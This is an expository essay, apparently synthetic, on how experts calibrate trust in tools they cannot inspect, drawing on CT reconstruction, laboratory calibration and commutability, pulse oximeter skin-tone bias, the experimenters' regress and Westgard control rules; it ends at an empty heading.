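# Calibrated trust in tools whose workings the expert user cannot inspect

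## What calibrated trust means when a tool cannot be inspected

Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with a tool's reliability on the case at hand. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in that field wanted to know why pilots, ships' crews and plant operators sometimes followed a faulty automatic system and sometimes ignored a good one. The same question arises for any expert who cannot inspect how their tools work, such as a radiologist with a scanner, a technician with a blood analyser, and now a scientist with an AI model. They cannot judge a result by retracing how the tool produced it, so they need other grounds for accepting or doubting it.

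A radiologist reads a low-dose chest CT (computed tomography) scan, looking for small nodules that might be early lung cancer. The scanner sends X-rays through the patient from many angles and measures how much each path absorbs. Software uses those measurements to work out what lies at each point in the body. Older software applies a fixed mathematical procedure, and its images become grainy at low doses. According to *Artificial intelligence in imaging diagnosis of liver tumors*, major manufacturers now offer scanners with deep learning reconstruction, in which a neural network that has learned from high-quality images helps turn the raw data into the picture. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Two Deep Image Reconstructions for a 320-Row CT*, describe how their employer, the scanner maker United Imaging Healthcare, built such a network for heart scans. Its engineers added artificial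 noise to standard-dose scan data to imitate a low dose, then trained the network to produce the clean image from the noisy data.

The images are usually better, and readers feel more confident in them. But Qurashi (2026) warns in *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that at very low doses or strong settings, the network may erase a faint finding or add a structure that does not exist. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* explains the problem for the equivalent software in MRI. Several different images can fit the same raw data, and the network tends to produce the one that resembles its training images, so an invented detail can look entirely realistic. A small nodule can also fade even when noise is low and every general measure of image quality improves.

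The radiologist can judge whether to trust the image by finding out how the software performs on similar scans or by comparing the image with a conventional reconstruction, but not by looking inside the network.

### Opacity

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the usual definition of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements. Most simulations are essentially opaque because they involve more computation than any person or group could follow.

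On this definition, a tool can be opaque to one person and not to another. Conventional reconstruction software is opaque to many radiologists, since its details are often trade secrets, but an engineer at the manufacturer could explain each step. With a neural network, the engineer is not much better off than the radiologist, and generally cannot explain why a given input leads to a given output despite knowing the design and the training data. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* follows the philosopher Anders Søgaard in calling this inference opacity, and separates it from training opacity, where experts cannot explain how the training data produced the network's internal settings. Inference opacity is the problem for a user reading a single scan.

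Taken literally, Humphreys's definition covers almost every instrument, since one unknown step is enough and few people know every relevant step in a digital thermometer. A narrower definition is more useful: an *opaque tool* is one whose user cannot follow the steps from input to output well enough to judge a result by them. Philosophers have long argued, as Humphreys notes, over whether users must know what happens between input and output in order to know that the display shows something real. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, treats opacity as a practical trade-off between the value of the output and the difficulty of surveying the steps in time to act, and points out that physicists used simulations they could not survey. That seems the right way to look at the radiologist's position too. The software will stay opaque, so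 what matters is whether the radiologist has a practical way, other than inspection, to learn when it is likely to be wrong.

### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still builds on, defines trust as an attitude. It is the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. *Reliance* is behaviour: acting on the tool's output, whatever one believes about the tool. The two often go together, but a radiologist may distrust a new image reconstruction and use it anyway because the department has no time for a second one. An operator may also trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on is too much trouble.

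The standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the automation or to make bad decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

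False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who forget how rare the condition being detected is. If one scan in a thousand shows a disease, an alarm that catches every case but also goes off on 5% of healthy scans will produce about fifty false alarms for each true one. A user who starts to ignore the alarm will be right most of the time but will still miss the patient who has the disease.

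Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that trust in a tool can rest on: performance (what the tool does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). Users who cannot inspect a tool lack most of the process information. Purpose still helps, because a radiologist who knows that a network was built for heart images has a reason to doubt its results on livers. But users must rely mainly on performance, and one person's memory of past cases is a poor record of it, particularly when a tool fails rarely or fails without anyone noticing. People trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Trust in a tool can similarly rest on the institutions and practices around it, provided they produce information about how well the tool works.

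### Right on average, wrong by case

Lee and See use separate terms for the ways trust can fail to match a tool. *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the tool can do. Trust above the tool's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust varies with capability; it is poor when a wide range of capability produces only a narrow range of trust. *Specificity* can be functional or temporal. With high functional specificity, a person trusts particular functions or modes to different degrees. With high temporal specificity, a person's trust adjusts to changes from moment to moment, including changes in the situation. For the radiologist, functional specificity means not assuming that a tool that works well on adult chests will work well on a child's abdomen, and temporal specificity means becoming cautious again after a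 software update.

Calibration alone is not enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tool is right on 98% of routine cases and 60% of rare ones, and 5% of cases are rare. In 1,000 cases it makes 19 errors on the 950 routine ones and 20 on the 50 rare ones, so its overall accuracy is 96.1%. A user who has kept careful count puts its chance of being right at 96% in every case. This trust is almost perfect on average, but it is about two points too low on routine cases, which hardly matters, and 36 points too high on rare ones, where more than half of the errors occur. In Lee and See's terms, the overall calibration is good, but resolution and specificity are missing. More counting of the same kind would not help, because the overall figure is already correct. The user has to learn which cases are rare and keep a separate score for them.

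The word "calibration" has two other meanings in this field, and confusing them does harm. *Instrument calibration* compares a tool's readings with known values and corrects for the difference. A CT scanner, for example, should read zero for water. *Probability calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the output is right. If a program is calibrated in this sense, about 90% of the nodules it marks as 90% likely to be real are real. The calibration that Lee and See describe is a property of the user. A department can have the first kind without the others if its scanner reads water correctly but its detection program's confidence scores are too high and its radiologists believe every mark the program makes.

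### Four outcomes, and automation bias

When a person accepts or rejects a tool's output, there are four possible results. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* uses the names below.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and to act accordingly. In the example above, a user who accepts every output has 961 appropriate acceptances and 39 cases of overreliance. A user who rejects every output on a rare case avoids 20 errors but also rejects 30 right answers. To do better than either, a user needs some way to tell good outputs from bad within the rare group.

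Counts of this kind can overstate reliance, because people often reach the same answer as the tool by themselves. In the face-matching study, participants' first decisions already agreed with the AI in 89% of the cases where it was right and 26% of those where it was wrong. The labels also depend on hindsight. Accepting an output with a 2% chance of error may be sensible, even when that output turns out to be wrong.

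*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) describes the two kinds of error it leads to. A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation, as when a radiologist reports a blood vessel as a nodule because the software marked it as one. An *omission error* is failing to act because the tool gave no alert, as when a radiologist passes over a visible nodule that the software has not marked. One mechanism the paper describes is substitution, in which the tool's output replaces the person's own search for evidence. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that both experts and novices are prone to automation bias.

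### When a check is worth its cost

Users need a rule for deciding what to check, because nobody can check everything, and a user who did would gain little from the tool. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of AI agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks), one participant said that if they had to check every step, they would rather do the job alone.

Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong output, and *c* the cost of the check, in the same units as *L*. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the user pays *c* for certain and still suffers the errors that slip through, *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is the cheaper course when

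*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

With *p* = 0.02, *d* = 0.8 and *L* = 100, the left side is 1.6, so a check is worth up to 1.6. This simple version assumes that fixing a caught error is free and that a check never leads anyone to discard a right answer. If repair costs *R*, *L* − *R* replaces *L*.

For the tool that is 98% accurate on routine cases and 60% accurate on rare ones, with *d* and *L* as before, a check is worth 1.6 on a routine case and 32 on a rare one. Each check costs 5. A user who trusts the tool equally on both kinds of case sets *p* at 0.039 throughout, values a check at about 3.1, and so never makes one. Over 1,000 cases, never checking costs 3,900, checking every case costs 5,780, and checking only the rare cases costs 2,550. The user is right about the tool's average accuracy and uses a correct rule, but applying the rule to that average gives the wrong decision on every rare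 case.

Factories have used a version of this rule for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming held that, under certain conditions, a firm should inspect either all incoming parts or none. It should inspect them all if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of a defect found later, and none if the share is lower. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats Deming's example of a television maker that tested every circuit at $0.30 each. A bad circuit cost $30 to fix later, so testing would pay only if more than one circuit in a hundred was defective. The actual rate was 1.5 in ten thousand, and the needless tests added nearly $18 to the cost of each set. Papadakis stressed in 1985 that the rule assumes someone is monitoring the process continuously and no batch comes from a time when the process was out of control. Even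 a firm that stops inspecting therefore has to keep sampling parts to know what share is defective.

More recent models add detail to the same structure. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) defines the gain from checking as the chance of an AI error, times the chance of detecting it, times the net value of having the worker redo the task, minus the cost of the check. The net value shrinks if the worker is slow or likely to get the task wrong too. The paper also separates the worker's stakes from the institution's. A worker who bears little of the loss *L* may rationally skip a check that the hospital or the patient would want.

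Overestimating a tool's reliability can lose more time than underestimating it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who reads through an AI draft for errors. An error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. In this model, checking saves time once the error rate is above about 0.85%. For a tool well above that threshold, a worker who believes it ten times more reliable than it is loses about 33 minutes per task, counting the later damage, compared with about 7 for one who believes it ten times less reliable. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions about how people find errors, but it is reasonable to err on the side of suspicion when in doubt about an opaque tool.

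It takes a lot of work to establish that *p* is low enough to stop checking. In Lijo's example, 352 audited drafts in a row, all on the same kind of task, must be free of errors to give 95% confidence that the rate is below the threshold. If that kind of task makes up 5% of the work, a department would have to go through about 7,000 cases to collect that many.

This rule can explain all the practices that surround a good instrument. Calibration against known values lowers *p*, and tests before use give a first estimate of it. Routine checks for drift, meaning a change in performance over time, show when that estimate is out of date. Training on failures teaches users which cases have a high *p* and what an error looks like, which raises *d*. A well-calibrated confidence score estimates *p* for a single case. Independent checking raises *d* because a second reader who has not seen the tool's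 answer cannot be swayed by it. Automation bias can make *d* much lower than the first reader thinks. The cost *c* may be the tightest limit. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool pays for itself when it pulls set fields out of documents, even if people review everything, because checking costs so much less than doing the work. It argues that a tool does not pay for itself when the work is mostly judgement, because checking costs nearly as much as deciding.

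## Calibration and validation before use

A hospital laboratory that installs a new blood analyser has to decide how far to trust it before reporting any patient's result. The staff cannot follow every step by which the analyser turns serum into a number, but they can run it on *reference standards*, which are samples whose correct values are already known from a source other than the analyser. They use these standards to calibrate the analyser, then use other samples for *validation*, to show that it performs well enough for a stated purpose and range. A mistake at this stage carries over into every later decision about what to check.

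### Traceability

The value on a reference standard's label must itself be justified. For testosterone, the justification starts with pure hormone certified by Japan's national metrology institute. INSTAND, a German organisation that sends test samples to medical laboratories, uses this hormone to calibrate a slow but very accurate method. Its staff add a known amount of a heavier form of testosterone to a serum sample, and a mass spectrometer compares the two forms. Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) report in *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* that each reference value is based on six such measurements over three days. An analyser's manufacturer can use samples with values of this quality to set its working calibrator, then use that to set the calibrators it ships to customers.

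*Metrological traceability* is an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations that links a patient's result to an accepted reference. Every link adds uncertainty. If three links each independently contribute 1%, the total is √3%, or about 1.7%.

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *Practical considerations on redesigning internal quality control process to verify the traceability* that the maker and the laboratory share responsibility for the traceability chain. The international standard ISO 17511 requires the maker to tie its system to a higher reference. ISO 15189, the standard for medical laboratories, requires the laboratory to maintain traceability for the results it reports. The laboratory therefore has to know how the maker built its part of the chain, but makers often give too little information.

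A claim of traceability can also mislead. ALT is a liver enzyme that needs a form of vitamin B6 to work fully, and some routine tests for it leave the vitamin out. *Impact of implementing a category 1 external quality assurance scheme* reports that these tests read 18% low in Spanish laboratories, regardless of the instrument or the claimed traceability. Every supplier in Spain described its ALT method as traceable to the international reference method, but left users to decide whether to add the vitamin.

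### The calibration curve

Suppose the new analyser measures glucose in millimoles per litre. The laboratory runs two calibrators. The analyser reads 2.2 at a true 2.0 and 10.6 at a true 10.0. A straight line through these points has

slope = (10.6 − 2.2) / (10.0 − 2.0) = 1.05

intercept = 2.2 − 1.05 × 2.0 = 0.1

The reading is therefore 1.05 times the true value, plus 0.1. To correct a reading, the software subtracts 0.1 and divides by 1.05, so a patient's reading of 6.4 becomes 6.0. The correction matters here because the World Health Organization's range for impaired fasting glucose starts at 6.1.

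This line is called the *calibration curve*, even when it is straight. Two points always fit a line exactly, so they cannot show that the analyser's response bends, but a third calibrator could. If its true value is 6.0, the analyser should read 6.4. A reading of 6.9 would be corrected to about 6.5, which means the straight line is wrong in the middle. The line also cannot be relied on above 10.0. If the detector begins to saturate, a sample with a true value of 20.0 might read 19.0 instead of the predicted 21.1, and the software would report 18.0.

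Calibration also cannot reveal an error in the calibrators. Suppose the calibrator labelled 10.0 really contains 9.5. The analyser reads it as about 10.1, the laboratory calculates a slope of 0.98 and an intercept of 0.23, and the patient whose true value is 6.0 gets a result of 6.3. If the staff test the same calibrator again, the corrected result is 10.0, which matches the label and hides the error, so validation needs samples that were not used in the calibration.

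### What validation measures

| Property | Meaning | A typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Average difference from the true value | Measure samples with reference values |
| Imprecision | Scatter of repeated results on one sample | Measure the same sample many times over several days |
| Linearity | Whether results rise in proportion to the amount present | Mix a high and a low sample in known proportions |
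| Detection limit | Smallest amount the analyser can tell from none | Measure blanks and very weak samples |
| Interference | Error caused by other substances | Add the substance to half of a sample and compare the halves |
| Working range | Span over which the analyser is accurate enough to use | Repeat the tests at low, middle and high values |

Bias and imprecision need separate tests because averaging reduces imprecision but not bias. Suppose ten measurements of a sample with a reference value of 6.0 average 6.2, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The imprecision is 1.9%, usually reported as a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The bias is 0.2, or 3.3%. Chance alone would move the average of ten results by only about 0.04 (0.12/√10), so the bias is almost certainly real, and taking more measurements would not remove it.

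A single figure for bias can also hide errors that cancel out. Vierbaum and colleagues cite earlier work on a testosterone test made by Tosoh, which read too low at low concentrations and too high at high ones. Interference is a particular problem for hormone tests of this type, which use antibodies to detect one steroid and can detect similar ones by mistake, especially when the sample contains little of the target hormone.

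*Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies* (Shibeeb, 2026), a review of blood tests for tumour DNA, distinguishes three limits for measurements near zero. The limit of blank is the highest result to expect from a sample with none of the substance. The limit of detection is the lowest level the test will detect with a stated probability, and the limit of quantitation is the lowest level it can measure with acceptable precision. Better engineering cannot lower these limits indefinitely. If a blood sample of a given size contains three mutant DNA molecules on average, the chance that a particular sample contains none is e⁻³, about 5%, and even a perfect test would miss the mutation in those samples.

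The maker of a laboratory test has to produce the full set of performance figures, including detection limits and interference. The laboratory has the smaller task of verification, which means confirming that the main claims hold on its own machine, with its own staff and patients. Under US regulations, a laboratory using an unmodified test cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must show that it can match the maker's accuracy, precision and range of reportable results. It must also check that the maker's normal values suit its patients. A laboratory that modifies the test or builds its own must establish the detection limit and interference too. Hospitals run acceptance tests on imaging AI for similar reasons.

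Laboratories also run control samples every day and plot the results on control charts, but these samples are poor evidence of accuracy. As Cheng and colleagues explain, the target value of a routine control usually comes from measurements on analysers like the one it is meant to check. The control is at the bottom of the traceability chain, at the same level as patients' samples. If every analyser of a given model reads 10% low, the control's target will also be 10% low.

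### Commutability

All these tests assume that the analyser responds to a reference standard as it does to a patient's blood, which may not hold. Fresh blood does not keep, and no donor can supply enough of it at every concentration, so producers pool serum from many people, add the substance of interest, and stabilise or freeze-dry the mixture. *Commutability* means that a reference sample behaves in the tool as real samples do.

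Formally, a material is commutable for two methods if their results on it are related in the same way as their results on real samples. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification*, stress that commutability always depends on the methods as well as the material. The same vial can be commutable for one pair of methods and not for another.

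Suppose a routine analyser reads patients' samples 5% higher than an accurate reference method. If the laboratory tests it with a commutable control, which behaves like a patient's sample, a true value of 10.0 reads as 10.5 and the laboratory learns the right correction. But if a preservative in the control interferes with the analyser's chemistry, the control might read 9.0. The laboratory would then conclude that the analyser reads 10% low and divide every result by 0.9. A patient with a true value of 6.0, whose uncorrected result was 6.3, would get 7.0. The correction would increase the error from 5% to 17%, and the next control would not reveal this because its corrected result would be exactly right.

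Two methods can give different results for the same protein sample. A routine test often uses an antibody that binds to one part of a folded protein, while the reference method cuts the protein up and measures a fragment. If processing changes the protein's shape, the reference method still finds the full amount, but the antibody misses some of it. The same problem occurs outside medicine. Linsinger and colleagues mention a hard coal reference sample that gave different results in two methods because one laboratory had calibrated its method on other kinds of coal.

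To test for commutability, researchers measure fresh samples and the reference material with both methods. They calculate the average difference between the methods for the samples and for the material, and set a limit in advance on how far apart these two differences can be. If the whole uncertainty interval for the gap lies within the limit, the material is commutable. If the whole interval lies outside, the material is not commutable, and if the interval straddles the limit, the result is inconclusive. Linsinger and colleagues tested three reference materials for metals in blood this way, using 42 blood samples. Of 22 assessments, five showed commutability, one showed non-commutability and 16 were inconclusive. A laboratory may therefore have to rely on a reference material without knowing whether it is commutable.

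The difference can be large. In the 2000s the Dutch quality organisation SKML sent laboratories commutable samples for six enzymes along with its ordinary controls. *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future* (Ricós, Fernández-Calle and colleagues, 2022) reports that the coefficient of variation between laboratories ranged from 2.2% to 4.9% across the enzymes with the commutable samples, and from 4.6% to 10.8% with the ordinary controls. Since the programme sent both kinds to its participants, the most likely explanation is that much of the apparent disagreement came from the ordinary controls and would not have affected patients.

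Laboratories do not always agree more closely when samples are commutable, though. *Spanish society of laboratory medicine external quality assurance programmes* compares several national schemes in 2018. For ALT, disagreement was 10.0% in the Dutch scheme, which used commutable samples, and 4.9% in a Spanish scheme, which used ordinary ones. The schemes covered different laboratories with different mixes of instruments, so this comparison is much weaker than the Dutch one. But it fits the idea that an ordinary control can hide real differences between methods as well as create false ones.

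Vierbaum and colleagues found examples of both. In external proficiency tests in 2020 and 2021, INSTAND sent German laboratories fresh, unprocessed serum along with its usual processed samples. The fresh serum had to arrive within 50 hours of donation, and about 65% of the laboratories agreed to measure it. For each manufacturer's test, the researchers compared results for three hormones with reference values.

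Siemens's IMMULITE testosterone test gave results that averaged 3.6% below the reference value on the processed samples and 28.4% below it on fresh serum. A laboratory that checked only the processed samples would have thought its testosterone results very accurate. In one of three surveys, Beckman's progesterone test deviated more on the processed samples than on fresh serum, so a laboratory might have "corrected" an analyser that was measuring patients' blood acceptably. Even staff who follow the evidence they have would overtrust the first test and distrust the second.

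The processed samples were suitable for most of the 19 combinations of hormone and test. They were probably non-commutable in the two cases above, and four others remained unclear. A sound control can help identify a fault in the test itself. In 2020, BioMérieux's testosterone test read about 24% low on both kinds of sample, which pointed to such a fault. By the 2021 survey the error was below 14% on both, perhaps because the maker had recalibrated the test. But commutability does not help if the pass mark is too loose. The German scheme accepts any result within 35% of the reference value, so a laboratory with the average IMMULITE error on fresh serum would still have passed.

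### A device tested on too few kinds of people

Some devices use people as the reference samples for calibration. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood absorbs the two kinds of light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the device calculates a ratio from their absorption and uses a calibration curve to convert it into an oxygen saturation. To build the curve, the manufacturer has healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers measure the oxygen in their arterial blood directly.

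Skin pigment also absorbs light, and developers first worked on the technology with groups of people who were not racially diverse. In 2020 researchers at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests in hospital patients (summarised in Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2020). When the oximeter showed a saturation of 92% to 96%, the true value was below 88% in 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% of those from white patients. Among a second set of patients in intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17% and 6%.

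Race is only a rough guide to skin tone. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin tone with an optical instrument in 903 intensive care patients in England. They tested five oximeters the National Health Service had supplied for home use during the COVID-19 pandemic, and collected 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood readings. At the same true saturation, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin.

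Even a small upward shift in readings matters, because the home scheme told people to seek help at a reading of 94% or less. Depending on the device, patients whose true saturation was 92% or lower got a reading above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin, because the upward shift that hides low oxygen also prevents needless warnings.

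The usual measure of accuracy barely registers this. It is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the reading and the true value, which combines bias and scatter:

error² = bias² + scatter²

Suppose an oximeter's readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the average is correct for light skin but 1.5 points too high for dark skin. The root mean square error is 2.0 for light skin and 2.5 for dark skin, both below the limit of 3 that the FDA now proposes. But at a true saturation of 92%, 16% of readings for light skin are above 94%, compared with 40% for dark skin. A nurse who knows only the device's overall accuracy would trust it equally for both groups.

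Martin and colleagues note that the international standard for oximeters relies on this one measure, calls for tests on only ten people and sets no requirement for skin tone. In 2013 the FDA recommended, but did not require, testing on a range of skin tones. The FDA publishes a summary when it clears an oximeter, and Sleep Review, a trade magazine, describes an analysis which found that only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Some makers may have tested a range of skin tones without mentioning it, but a hospital could not have learned this from their summaries.

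The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), draft guidance, recommends much more: at least 150 healthy volunteers, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, and 3,000 or more pairs of readings. None of the volunteers should have taken part in the study that produced the calibration curve. At saturations above 85%, the average error should differ by less than 1.5 points both between groups and across a wide range of measured skin tone. Martin and colleagues think this may be too lenient, because the average errors of their five devices differed between groups by about that much or less, and the devices still missed far more cases of low oxygen in patients with dark skin.

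The guidance is still a draft. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA had put the final version on its second-tier list for the coming fiscal year, which covers documents it will publish if resources permit. The problem also keeps appearing in new settings. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which scoring based on oxygen readings found about 20% fewer breathing events in Black than in white participants.

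The cause of pulse oximeters' errors on darker skin is fairly well understood. In an experiment on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment weakens the change in red-light absorption as oxygen falls, so the oximeter's output changes too little. It is less certain how much this harms patients. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, found that low oxygen missed by the oximeter is probably more common in Black patients, but judged the evidence on unequal clinical effects insufficient for firm conclusions.

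### The experimenters' regress

Researchers could expose the oximeter's error because they had a better method, the arterial blood test, to compare it with. An instrument that measures something nobody has measured before can't be checked this way. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that this leads to a circle, which he called the *experimenters' regress*. Scientists must see whether the instrument gives the right result to know whether it works, but they need a working instrument to know what the right result is.

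Collins's main case was the search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that heavy aluminium bars in his laboratory were picking them up. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. To know whose detectors worked, physicists had to know whether the waves were there, which was what the detectors were meant to show. Collins concluded that the experiments could not settle the matter by themselves, and that physicists settled it partly through social judgements, such as whose skill and honesty to trust.

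Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes about the history and philosophy of experiment, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that scientists can test an instrument with a *surrogate signal*, a known input that stands in for the unknown one. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their bars. Their detectors and methods of analysis found the pulses, and their analysis did so better than Weber's. If an instrument detects known signals of a given strength but finds none in the real data, that is evidence that no signals of that kind and strength were there.

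Collins answered that the test assumes the surrogate signal resembles a real gravitational wave. Weber could argue that gravitational waves might have a different shape from the pulses, one that his analysis was better at finding. But the surrogate signal was one part of a larger case against Weber. Franklin pointed out that the critics had also tried Weber's analysis on their own data and still found nothing. They had uncovered mistakes in his work too, including apparent matches between two detectors whose records were actually hours apart.

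This dispute is about commutability, because a surrogate breaks the circle only if the instrument responds to it as it would to the real signal. The processed serum in the German survey was a bad surrogate for patients' blood in the IMMULITE testosterone test. The researchers could discover this because a mass spectrometer gave them the true values for both kinds of serum. Anyone who scores a language model on invented test cases likewise assumes that the model responds to them as it would to real ones. Franklin's reply is therefore strongest where an independent method can check the surrogate.

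Blood tests for leftover cancer are hard to validate because there may be no more sensitive test to check them against. After treatment for lymphoma or leukaemia, a test may find a trace of tumour DNA in a patient who otherwise seems well. If one test is positive in 20% of such patients and another in 10%, the first may be more sensitive, or it may produce more false alarms. Shibeeb explains why the available substitutes for natural DNA fragments are of limited help. Producers often make them from mechanically broken DNA or small loops of bacterial DNA, which can work well in the later steps of the test but do not reproduce the losses when a laboratory extracts DNA from a patient's plasma. No single commercial material matches natural fragments in every respect, and a poor choice can make a test look more sensitive than it is.

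Digital PCR can independently check part of a blood test for remaining cancer. It splits a sample into thousands of tiny reactions and counts those containing the target, which can establish how many copies of a known mutation a reference sample contains. This checks the test's counting but not its extraction of DNA, and it cannot show where the DNA came from. Ageing blood cells also acquire mutations, and a test can correctly detect one of these in a patient who has no cancer left. Sequencing the patient's blood cells as well can rule out many of these mutations as signs of cancer.

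For the rest, Shibeeb suggests tying the test to clinical decisions by following patients in trials and setting the threshold according to who relapses. Relapse is evidence that does not depend on the test, so it avoids the regress, but it takes months or years to appear. Outcomes are also hard to interpret once doctors act on the test results. If a patient tests positive, has more treatment and stays well, the treatment may have worked or the test may have been wrong.

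## Routine checks for drift

Validation shows that an analyser worked well during the weeks the laboratory tested it. As reagents age, lamps dim and engineers replace parts, its results can drift while looking as plausible as before. Laboratories look for this drift through *quality control*, repeated checks during use that the tool still performs as it did when validated.

The basic laboratory check is to measure the same control sample every day. The results are poor evidence of accuracy but much better evidence of change, because a stable sample should give the same result today as last month even if the value on its label is wrong.

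### The control chart

Before relying on a control, staff measure it at least 20 times on different days while the analyser is running well, and calculate the mean and the standard deviation (SD). Gruber, Hausch and Mueller (2024), in *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, advise laboratories to treat the maker's figures only as a guide. For a glucose control that averages 6.0 with an SD of 0.12, the staff draw a *Levey–Jennings chart* with lines at 6.0 and at 1, 2 and 3 SD on either side, then plot each new result against its date. As long as nothing changes, about 95% of points fall within 2 SD (5.76 to 6.24) and 99.7% within 3 SD (5.64 to 6.36). When a point falls outside the chosen limit, the staff reject the run and hold back patients' results until they know the cause.

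In the 1950s, laboratories set the control limit at 2 SD. This caused too many false alarms when automated analysers began running many tests at once, as Ricós, Fernandez-Calle and colleagues recount in *Internal quality control* (2022). A single control on a sound analyser falls outside 2 SD 4.55% of the time. Most laboratories run at least two controls per test, at different concentrations. With two, the chance that at least one falls outside is 1 − 0.9545², or 8.9%, so a laboratory with 20 tests would get nearly two false alarms in every round of controls. With a 3 SD limit, the chance of a false alarm on each test drops to about 0.5%.

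The wider limit also misses more real faults. Suppose the analyser shifts upwards by 2 SD, so that the glucose control averages 6.24. A result then crosses the 3 SD limit only if it is more than 1 SD above that new average, which happens 16% of the time. With two controls per run, at least one crosses the limit in 1 − 0.84² of runs, or about 29%. A 2 SD limit would catch the shift in 75% of runs.

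In the 1980s, James Westgard proposed that laboratories look for suspicious patterns as well as single extreme results. His *Westgard rules* have short names, such as 1:3s for one result more than 3 standard deviations from the mean.

| Rule | Reject the run if | What it mainly detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1:3s | One result is beyond 3 SD | Bias or extra scatter |
| 2:2s | Two results in a row are beyond 2 SD on the same side | Bias |
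| R:4s | In one run, one control is more than 2 SD high and another more than 2 SD low | Extra scatter |
| 4:1s | Four results in a row are beyond 1 SD on the same side | Smaller bias |
| 10:x | Ten results in a row are on the same side of the mean | Small, lasting bias |

Combining rules works because moderate deviations rarely occur together on a sound analyser but often do on a faulty one. With two controls per run, a laboratory that adds the 2:2s rule to the 3 SD limit catches the 2 SD shift in 41% of runs instead of 29%, while the false alarm rate rises only from 0.5% to 0.6%.

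Rules that use results from several runs can detect more errors. Westgard and Bayat (2025), in *Reply to Christelli et al*, describe a test for the blood protein alpha-1 antitrypsin, for which a laboratory added the 4:1s and 10:x rules to the first three. The calculated chance of detecting a medically important error rose from 15% to 69%, and false alarms rose from 1% to 3%. Westgard and Bayat say that better rules do not make the tests themselves more accurate, just as a smoke detector does not make a house less flammable. They were answering a study that had expected such an improvement.

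The staff's response to an alarm matters as much as the rule that triggers it. Measuring the same control again is a poor test, because after the 2 SD shift a repeat measurement of one control would fall inside the 3 SD limit 84% of the time. Gruber and colleagues recommend opening a fresh vial instead. If the fresh vial reads at the usual level, the old one had probably evaporated or spoiled. If it also fails, the staff stop reporting results, find and fix the fault, and run the controls again. Then they retest stored patient samples in batches of ten, working backwards from the alarm until they reach a batch in which no result needs correction.

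This takes hours, so a laboratory with many false alarms has a strong reason to stop taking them seriously. Yet the old 2 SD limit remains popular. *Control interno de la calidad* reports two worldwide surveys of about 700 laboratories, in which 55% used it in 2017 and 59% in 2021. Some of these laboratories may treat it only as a warning.

### The sigma metric

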